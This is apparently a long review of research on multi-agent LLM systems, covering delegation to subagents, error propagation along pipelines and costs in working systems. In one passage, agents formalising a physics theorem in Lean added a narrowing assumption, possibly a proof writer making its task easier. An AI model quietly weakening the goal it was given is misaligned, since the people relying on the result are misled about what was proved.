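Looking up five facts is a small task for one model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on longer tasks from six benchmarks. They kept the tools, task prompts and total budget (about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt) the same and varied how the agents were organised. One agent did the whole task or several agents shared it. The agents in a team could work independently, debate as equals, report to an orchestrator, or report to an orchestrator while also exchanging messages with each other.

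The table compares one agent with an orchestrator and three subagents.

| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (hard web searches) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
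| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. On a financial question, a single agent searched the news, opened company filings and then explored one source after another, but its search was not broad enough. With an orchestrator, one subagent read the news, another read the filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

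To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the item. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one subagent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third subagent did anything necessary.

Because the token budget was fixed, coordination left fewer tokens for the task. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average and single agents 7.2, so the teams had about a quarter as many tokens per turn. A fixed budget is a fair way to compare the two structures, but people who delegate often expect to use more tokens. For example, Anthropic reported a 90.2% gain over a single agent with a research system that uses several times as many tokens.

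Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents is unlikely to help. The table is consistent with this, since all three benchmarks above 45% showed small or large losses. Below 45%, only financial research gained much, so a low score doesn't guarantee that an orchestrator will help. The journal version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

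The paper's statistical model is less informative than the rule. It explains 36.0% of the variation in success on held-out data using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Adding sixteen terms for communication, errors and their interactions raises this to 37.3%. The samples from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also had only 20 tasks each, so any one model's score on either benchmark has a margin of error of about 20 points.

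### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 in this experiment, and that an orchestrator limited this to a factor of 4.4.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Average turns | Error amplification in the run records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
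| Orchestrator and subagents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus messages between subagents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause during a run, not how many answers are wrong. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. With an orchestrator, the ratio was almost exactly 1. After Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures, the amplification factor by itself had no significant relation to success.

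The ranking still makes sense because the system with independent agents joined their outputs without comparing them, so nothing could catch a mistake. An orchestrator checks every result before using it. One kind of error, failing to use facts established earlier, fell from 16–25% with a single agent to 8% with an orchestrator. But the overall accuracy gained from checking did little more than offset the accuracy lost to coordination.

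### Whether models delegate when they should

If delegation helps with some tasks and hurts with others, an orchestrator needs to tell them apart. *MS-Eval* tests this ability on 166 office tasks, such as turning a set of research papers into a presentation. Annotators judged that 89 called for subagents and that one agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. They based these labels on how much work could run in parallel and how much reading subagents could keep out of the main context, so the labels concern efficiency more than accuracy.

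The table shows how often each model delegated in the two groups. The last column compares each model's success rate on the tasks it delegated with its success rate when working alone on those same tasks.

| Model | Delegated when needed | Delegated when not needed | Relative change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% | +29% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 84.3% | 59.7% | +19% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.1% | 50.6% | +5% |
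| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% | +3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2% | 57.1% | +2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% | −15% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% | −25% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% | −26% |

GPT-5.6-Sol delegated nearly everything, made no useful distinction between the two groups, and cost $4.20 more per task than when it worked alone. Kimi-K3 delegated least among the models that gained. Across all 166 tasks, its success rate rose by 10.2 points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. But Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished between the two groups about as well as Kimi-K3 did and still lost accuracy, so good choices about when to delegate aren't enough to improve accuracy.

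The descriptions of the available subagents also affect the decision, though a developer could easily mistake a model's tendency to delegate for a fixed trait. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated 9.0% of the tasks that didn't need it when its subagents had general roles such as "explorer" and "coder". With specialist roles such as "financial market analyst", it delegated 57.1% of them, but the share of tasks where it should have delegated and didn't fell from 52.8% to 16.8%.

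When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' delegation plans, it followed them closely, but its success rate on those tasks was about the same as when it worked alone. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer critical steps, the benchmark's measure of speed, at roughly three times the cost.

The researchers also compared individual runs in the two set-ups and found 625 in which the delegating set-up did better and 703 in which it did worse. The main agent hadn't delegated anything in 305 of the better runs and 254 of the worse ones, so some of the measured effect of delegation must come from the different standing instructions or from ordinary variation between runs. In more than half of the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, a subagent's failure carried through to the result.

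### Gains on research mathematics

*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers used 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 8 of them (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system they call a phased organisation solved 18 (78%).

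Lattimer and colleagues borrowed ideas from research on human organisations. Agents that work together tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which the researchers call an "idea basin". Their system makes agents explore alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer. In a separate test, ProgramLab, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and choosing it gained up to 13 points.

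All three mathematics results come from systems with several agents. They show that how the agents are organised matters a great deal, but a system that beats independent agents may not beat one agent given the whole budget. In Kim and colleagues' tests, independent agents did clearly worse than a single agent.

First Proof (2026), a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems, tested both a single model and a program that organises many model calls. In October, the single model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 7 of 10 problems correctly from a direct prompt, at a total cost of $36. The program, ProofCouncil, answered 9 correctly for $1,888. The extra calls also improved the references to earlier work, which reviewers found adequate in 7 solutions instead of 4.

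ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much and didn't rely on GPT-6 Astra alone. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five models for it, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. The two additional solutions could come from the way the models were organised, the other models or the larger budget. A mathematician who needs a proof may find the $1,888 well spent whichever of these explains the result.

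### Why the results differ

The most obvious requirement for delegation is that the task has independent parts, which explains the contrast between financial research and PlanCraft. Software is often closer to PlanCraft, because a change in one file can require changes in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment in which leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. The agents worked as equals without an orchestrator, so the result is only indirect evidence about two-stage pipelines.

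Delegation still did harm with the books, even though no title depended on any other, because the orchestrator had to describe books it didn't recognise. A mathematics problem comes with a complete statement that a program can copy unchanged into every context, whereas a bare title leaves more to interpretation. By the data-processing argument, an executor can't recover from the brief what the orchestrator left out.

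Whether the orchestrator can check what comes back also matters. A second agent can look for a faulty step in a proof without knowing how the first agent found the proof. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, the orchestrator had no web access and received only a final answer. For a 2026 book, it could check the year only against its own memory, the source of the mistaken song. Systems that require a source link for every conclusion, as SearchSwarm does, give the orchestrator more information for checking the answer.

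Delegation can help more when a task would strain one agent's context. The five-item requests probably never came near that limit, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of delegation but left little room for its main benefit. In *MS-Eval*, by contrast, subagents most often improved a run by keeping heavy reading out of the main context, which made 148 successful runs cheaper or faster.

Several of the models tested are well behind the best of late 2026. The four that Stojanovska and colleagues used date from 2025, and Kim and colleagues' main results come from models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It isn't clear whether newer models would gain more or less from delegation. A stronger single agent leaves less room for improvement, but a stronger orchestrator may write better briefs and make better use of the answers. When Kim and colleagues tried three later models on BrowseComp-Plus,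 using an orchestrator raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. With the older models, the average gain on that benchmark was close to zero.

*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) also found that stronger models delegate better. In its tests of the software company Writer's own product on 22 tasks, delegation to subagents was reliable enough to use only with the two strongest of six models. But in *MS-Eval*, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026, were less accurate when they delegated. The single-agent comparison is therefore still necessary with newer models, and a developer can run it easily by giving one model the executors' tools and the user's original request.

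## Studies that follow an error from one stage to the next

End-to-end accuracy can show that a pipeline does worse than a single model, but not which stage caused the drop. Researchers found GPT-5's mistake about "The Night We Met" by reading the messages between the two calls. To trace hundreds of errors, researchers either plant a known mistake at one stage and look for it in later ones, or record the answer at every stage and note where it first went wrong.

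Researchers who plant an error know exactly what to search for, but the planted error may be unlike those that models make themselves. A program that changes figures at random will sometimes produce an absurd one, whereas a model's own mistakes often look plausible to other models, which tend to make the same ones. Recording natural errors avoids this problem, but they cluster on hard questions, where the later stages might have failed even without them.

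In most of these studies, the stages pass on facts, drafts or proposed answers rather than briefs. The results still matter for two-stage pipelines because a brief often contains facts that the executor can't check.

### A wrong figure in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

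Their example concerns Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report. A rise of 8.3% implies about $65.7 billion the year before, so on the example's own numbers costs had actually fallen by about 4%. At the first stage, anyone with the filing could find the error by comparing one number. By the third, a checker would have to trace the explanation back to a percentage and the percentage back to two figures. (The example is best read as an illustration, since its error of 12.8% is smaller than those in the experiment.)

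A program planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real filings. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o, working without any documents, looked for suspicious claims, and a program compared the numbers with the correct values.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
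|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned figures into calculations, and fell again when the writer turned calculations into prose. The reviewer made little difference. Singh and Pawar conclude that rewriting hides errors. That probably explains part of the drop, but a writer who leaves out a figure also removes any error in it. In a separate run without checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. The detection rates don't appear to distinguish hidden errors from missing ones, so they may overstate how much harder detection becomes.

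Four other models also checked the researcher's output without documents, with detection rates from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Wrong amounts were harder to spot than wrong percentages, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are. Singh and Pawar call this limit a structural ceiling, but it applies only to checkers that have no source to consult.

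### Why the final check changed almost nothing

Singh and Pawar next ran the whole chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. All the checks used the same kind of program, which compared numbers with reference values and allowed a 2% difference.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
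|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The final check could report an error, but no agent came after it to correct the report. The report therefore stayed the same, and the drop from 60.7% to 58.4% is presumably ordinary variation between runs. Singh and Pawar give a different reason, that the information needed to verify the original claim no longer exists by the end. They also say that only the position of the checks varied, but the early gates differed from the final check in passing corrections on to the next agent. The experiment is good evidence that correcting errors early works, but it doesn't show how well a final check would do if it could send the report back to the writer.

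The gates rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions. But in 87 of the 266, the later agents dropped the wrong figure without replacing it, which left a gap in the report. These gaps probably explain the lower consistency score. The scoring model didn't have the true figures, so it could rate a fluent report with a false number above an accurate one with a gap.

### The Markov model and where gates belong

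Singh and Pawar summarise the process as a Markov model, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. An error begins as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally an invisible error in an approved conclusion. The chance of escaping at each handoff is one minus the gate's detection rate:

| Handoff | Gate's detection rate | Escape probability |
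|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Multiplying the three escape probabilities gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, lower than the measured 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers that the gates failed to match after rounding or a change of format. They recommend putting the first gate between researcher and analyst and the second between analyst and writer, and leaving out the third if money is short. More generally, they suggest a check just before any step that makes facts harder to verify, such as merging the results of parallel agents or saving a result to long-term memory.

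The advice is sensible, but the model multiplies the probabilities as if the second gate caught 51.7% of the errors that escaped the first. The first two gates would then have caught 88% of the errors, yet all three together caught only 76.9%. The rates must therefore be shares of all 346 errors, including those an earlier gate had already flagged. The second and third gates caught about one in sixteen of the 24.6% of errors that escaped the first. Han's calculations for checkers with a shared blind spot suggest such a low rate, since all three gates matched numbers in the same way.

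The 89.3% also makes detection at the last handoff look worse than it was. Only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the text when the writer had finished. The third gate flagged 10.7% of the original errors, which is about 43% of those that remained. The same calculation gives 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second, so detection did get worse once the analysis had become prose.

Singh and Pawar also claim that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined, but no run used it alone. The analyst's text still contained 70.2% of the planted errors with gates and 92.2% without them. In the writer's text, the figures were 24.6% and 65.9%. About half of the final advantage therefore appeared only after the second gate, although the first gate's corrections may have continued to help.

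### Finding the stage where an error began

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) instead recorded errors that occurred naturally. The planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question rather than writing a plan. The executor sees this proposal and gives its own answer, then the critic sees both and gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions.

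When the final answer is wrong, a simple rule assigns the blame. If the executor was right, the critic is responsible. If the executor was wrong but the planner was right, the executor is responsible. If both were wrong, the error began with the planner. Planners' error rates varied greatly by model and dataset:

| Planner | PythonIO (programming) | AGIEval (exam questions) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
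| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 40.5% | 28.6% |

According to Barrak, the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with the planner. The paper gives no percentage, but its other figures make it possible to work one out for AGIEval. Barrak reports how often each model repaired a wrong answer from the previous stage or damaged a right one. The percentages are consistent with shares of all AGIEval runs:

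| Model | Executor repaired | Executor damaged | Critic repaired | Critic damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

Over 2,104 runs, this comes to 179 repairs and 30 cases of damage. The planners were wrong 377 times and the final answers 228 times. At most 30 of those 228 failures began with the executor or the critic, so at least 87% began with the planner.

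Claude's 10.0% is by far the highest figure for an executor, partly because in one of its three pipelines Claude followed GPT-4o, whose many errors gave it more to repair. Claude repaired roughly half of the wrong answers it received, compared with about one in seven for Gemini and about one in twelve for GPT-4o. Most of the wrong answers GPT-4o received came from GPT-4o itself.

The blame rule identifies the stage where a wrong answer first appeared, which isn't always the stage that caused the failure. If all three stages get a hard question wrong, the failure is attributed to the planner even if the executor would have made the same mistake alone. A better planner would therefore prevent fewer than 87% of the failures.

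Barrak also attributes large gains in accuracy to a structured handoff, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed, validated format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But Claude's first answers in the structured pipelines were already right 96% of the time, before any handoff. Most of the gain must have come from another change, probably to the prompt for the first call.

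### Chains in which later agents reduce errors

In Barrak's AGIEval runs, later stages removed about six times as many errors as they added. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also found that errors can shrink along a chain. They had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B write on ten subjects, including DNA and the Roman Empire, in chains of two or three agents. They split every answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 (fully supported by reference facts and a judge model) to 1 (unsupported).

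In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The changes to individual claims suggest why. From one agent to the next, the agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims and weakened 19.4%, while 21.3% remained as errors and 7.3% got worse. The agents deleted another 11.4%, so some of the improvement came from saying less, and in 3.8% of cases they spoiled or removed a claim that had been right.

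The main experiment can't separate the effect of the chain from the effect of the models. Each model's average score is identical to the score for one position, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first, DeepSeek second and Llama third. The decline in scores (lower is better) might only mean that Llama gives better answers. A smaller test that varied the order gives better evidence, and in that test seeing earlier answers does seem to have helped GPT-5.3. It averaged 0.418 when it answered first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two chains where it answered last. Its factual accuracy was close to 0.79 in either position.

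These agents had two advantages over those in the financial chain. Each one received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, which should raise *r*, the two-stage formula's term for the chance of succeeding despite a bad brief. Their topics were also general knowledge, so a later model could correct a false statement about DNA from its training, whereas it would be much less likely to have learned Boeing's costs to the nearest billion.

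### Predicting how far an error will spread

Following every error through every possible workflow would be expensive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict the spread from measurements of individual agents. Their method, REPA, has four steps:

1. Run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have a judge model compare the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.
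3. From many such pairs, estimate two matrices for each agent. *A* describes how differences in earlier outputs combine into a difference in the agent's input, and *M* describes how that becomes a difference in its output.
4. For a new task, measure only the initial difference, then apply each agent's matrices in the order of the workflow.

Suppose errors are measured on a single scale, a planted error has size 1, and the first agent passes on 0.6 of it. If 0.9 of that reaches the second agent's input, and the second agent passes on half of what it receives, the predicted difference in the final answer is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. If the second agent also sees the planted error directly, the method adds the contribution from that route.

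Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a fixed number of feedback rounds, and a mesh. They predicted how the experimental conditions would rank by how strongly errors spread, then compared that ranking with the measured one. On HotpotQA, the rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Direct regression, which predicts the final difference from the initial one and ignores the stages between, averaged 0.47.

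They also built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas and question-answering datasets, and tested one of the models on it. The correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA is less good at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error on HotpotQA was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. A developer could use it to find the more vulnerable of two workflows, but not to estimate how many answers an error will spoil. The judge was told the type of planted error and instructed to ignore it, so its scores weren't fully blind.

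REPA can also help identify which prompt to repair. Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents in each workflow, which lowered accuracy to about 0.17. Restoring only the prompt that REPA selected raised it to about 0.31, close to the intact system's 0.32.

Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, when every agent that received the shared input saw the same factual error, compared with 2 to 4 points when only one agent saw it. An orchestrator that copies one wrong assumption into all its briefs creates the more harmful situation, because no executor has the correct version to compare it with.

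### Passing on sources and asking questions

The gates in the financial chain worked because they had the correct figures to compare with. Two other remedies, sending information about a claim along with it and asking questions at the handoff, don't need known correct answers.

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents that each wrote a summary for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset whose evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. In one version, each agent received only the previous summary. In the other, each agent received a structured record with the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and its history so far.

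| Chain | Same meaning after five agents, text only | Same meaning after five agents, with the record |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

More than half of the loss in the mixed chain occurred at one step, when Mistral 7B took over from Llama 3.1 8B and the share fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. All the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately, so the improvement may have come mostly from giving the claim its own field, which makes it easy to copy. The method doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false claim would arrive as intact as a true one, though still marked as unsupported.

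In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested which information is worth sending to the next step. They invented 100 claims, each repeated on several web pages but traceable to a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the sourcing of 97 correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the sourcing to the summary reduced this to 3.

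Giving the executor raw evidence about the sources helped much less than giving it a verdict. In a test on 30 of the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 22 as established when it received a graph of which page cited which, and none when it received the verdict. Supplying a verdict works only if the earlier model gets it right, and it matters most for cheaper executors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never presented a weakly sourced claim as established when they were given the pages.

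Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a system called AgentAsk, in which a separate model with 4 billion parameters, rather than the executor, asks questions. It reads each message between agents and either lets it pass or sends a short question to one of them. It learned first from a larger model's examples, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for questions that settled a problem and penalised it for asking too often.

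With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 points in four existing multi-agent systems. GPT-5 in the same questioning role raised it by 4.4 to 4.7 points. On school mathematics problems in one of the systems, AgentAsk increased response time by 8% and cost by about 5%, while GPT-5 increased them by 29% and 34%.

One question resolved 82.5% of the cases where a message left out information, but only 49.5% of those where an agent lacked the necessary skill. A case counted as resolved when AgentAsk judged that no further question was needed, so some errors may have remained.

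Nobody has compared gates, source labels and questions on the same errors, so the existing results don't show which is best. The three methods also rely on different information. In the complaints example, a gate could compare a delivery date with the order records. A label could show the executor that the courier's fault is only the customer's allegation. A question to the orchestrator could recover its decision that a parcel left out in the rain counts as damaged goods. But AgentAsk only questions other agents, so it can't recover anything the employee never told them.

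## What reports and logs from working systems show

Developers who run a two-stage pipeline as a product see what users ask for and what the answers cost, whereas researchers choose the tasks in their experiments. Some developers publish what they learned, but their accounts can rarely show what caused an improvement. Developers tend to change prompts, tools and models together, rather than trying to change one thing at a time as researchers do, and they seldom keep the old system running for comparison. They also write mostly about systems that stayed in use and errors that somebody noticed. Still, their accounts give details that experiments usually lack, such as how briefs fail in practice and what the money is spent on.

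### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) is one of the fullest accounts. It describes Research, a Claude feature that answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents.

A lead agent (the orchestrator) first plans the investigation and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these and starts more subagents if something is missing. A separate agent then matches the claims in the finished report to passages in the sources. The lead agent has to wait for every subagent in a group, so it can't redirect one that has misinterpreted its brief, and one slow search delays the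 whole answer.

Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent also wrote very short briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The brief could reasonably be read in at least two ways, and the subagents had no way to divide those readings among themselves.

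Anthropic's developers responded by changing the lead agent's standing instructions. Each brief now had to state an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task. Under new rules about effort, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents. The account is good evidence that vague briefs cause trouble, but it doesn't show how much the fuller ones helped, because Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures for either change.

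Some failures had causes other than the briefs. Human testers noticed that the agents chose pages designed to rank well in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. When users complained that the agents missed obvious information, the developers couldn't tell whether the problem was the queries, the sources or the tools until they began recording every step. Poor tool descriptions also misled agents. The developers had one agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A tool description is a reusable prompt, so rewriting it this way was a small version of the prompt searches that researchers run on benchmarks.

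### A vague brief and a full one

In the complaints example, suppose the orchestrator wants to know whether one courier is behind most of the 40 complaints about late delivery. A vague brief might read:

> Look into the late-delivery complaints.

An executor could reasonably respond by counting the complaints by month, summarising what customers wrote or drafting apologies. A brief with all four parts might read:

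> Find out whether one courier delivered more than half of the 40 orders in the attached list of late-delivery complaints. Look up each order in the order records and note the courier, the date the parcel left the warehouse and the date it arrived. Don't rely on the complaint for the courier's name, because customers often get it wrong. Return a table with one row per order, followed by a one-sentence answer. Write "unknown" if the records don't name a courier. Other agents are handling damaged goods and billing, so don't examine those complaints, and don't contact customers or issue refunds.

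The second brief specifies what the executor should look up, which source to trust, what to return and where to stop, but it could still be a bad brief. If one courier carries 80% of the company's parcels, it will probably account for most of the late ones even if it is no slower than the others. An executor that followed the brief exactly would then give a true answer that might lead the company to blame the wrong courier. For a fair comparison, the orchestrator should have asked for the share of each courier's parcels that arrived late.

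The four parts also leave out the user's own words and what the orchestrator has already found. SearchSwarm's briefs do include the orchestrator's findings. An executor with both would be more likely to detect that it had been given the wrong question.

### The 90.2% gain and the fifteenfold token use

Anthropic reported that its research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system succeeded by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

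The 90.2% appears to be a relative gain, so if the single agent scored 40, the system would have scored 76. If the test has a maximum score, the single agent can't have reached more than about 53% of it. The test therefore left plenty of room for improvement, which is likely if the developers built it around the broad questions the system was designed for.

Anthropic doesn't say that the two systems had the same token budget, which its own analysis suggests matters a great deal. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they can use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% therefore measures the benefit of the whole system, including the extra tokens, not just delegation.

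The figure for token use has a different baseline, which is ordinary chat. Systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as chats, and single agents used about 4 times as many. The fifteenfold figure therefore overstates how many more tokens delegating uses, because a single agent doing research would also use far more than a chat. By these figures, systems with several agents used just under 4 times as many tokens as single agents, although people probably gave them different tasks. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide, compares the two directly and puts the ratio at 3 to 10 for equivalent tasks. It attributes the extra tokens to copying context into each agent, exchanging messages and summarising results.

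Anthropic reported that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time for complex questions by up to 90% compared with its own earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. But according to the later guide, systems with several agents often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more work. The guide describes thoroughness, not speed, as the main benefit of running agents in parallel.

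### Costs and failures in a five-month project

Few developers publish the full cost of running their systems. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) is an exception. The three physicists, from the Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics, had agents translate a theorem about chains of quantum particles into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The agents wrote a library of about 227,000 lines from February to June 2026.

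The orchestrator chose each subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and class of model. For difficult proofs, it often sent a cheap "scout" first to search the existing Lean library and write a memo of useful results. The orchestrator then attached the memo to the brief for a more expensive proof writer. Lu and colleagues report that finding the right existing result often saved the most effort.

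| Role | Calls | Total cost | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 219 | $8,702 | $40 |
| Proof writer | 967 | $7,545 | $8 |
| Library scout | 269 | $1,043 | $4 |
| All others | 864 | $2,915 | $3 |

The orchestrator cost about three-quarters as much as all the other roles combined. In AgentCARD, the writer produced only one plan, and the executor was the expensive role. This orchestrator ran throughout long sessions, and each of its calls carried a large context. Across all roles, the models processed about 265 input tokens for every output token. The $20,206 total excludes the automated reviewers and some work on a fixed-price subscription, which would have cost about $1,594 at normal rates.

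Lean rejects invalid proofs, so in most of the remaining failures the agents proved something other than what the physicists wanted. In the first round, they added an assumption that holds only for a small class of cases. This made the theorem much narrower than intended, and many later results depended on it. On another occasion, the agents wrote about 2,000 lines on chains with no particles and systems of dimension zero, which have no physical meaning. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was keeping the agents to the intended mathematics.

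In the two-stage formula, a reliable check on the executor's work raises *s*, so a larger share of the remaining failures comes from unfaithful briefs. The project roughly fits that pattern, but Lu and colleagues attribute the narrower theorem to the agents as a group, so the fault could have begun in the orchestrator's brief or in a proof writer's attempt to make its task easier.

Checking on subagents can also increase an orchestrator's token use. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session that used four Claude Code subagents to restructure part of a program. Three of them finished within about 12 minutes, compared with roughly 25 if they had worked in turn. But two had to read through the same part of the code separately. Twice, when Garg had the orchestrator check on the subagents' progress, it copied a subagent's entire record into its own context, adding tens of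 thousands of tokens each time. That text stayed there for the rest of the session, which defeated one of the main purposes of using subagents.

The orchestrator's assessment was that these checks had used more resources than the duplicated work. Garg had no measurements to confirm this and treats it as a hypothesis. In a later session, Garg discovered that subagents don't receive the special instructions active in the main conversation unless the orchestrator passes them on. Garg had assumed this happened automatically, an easy mistake when the user sees only one conversation.

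### Advice to use fewer subagents

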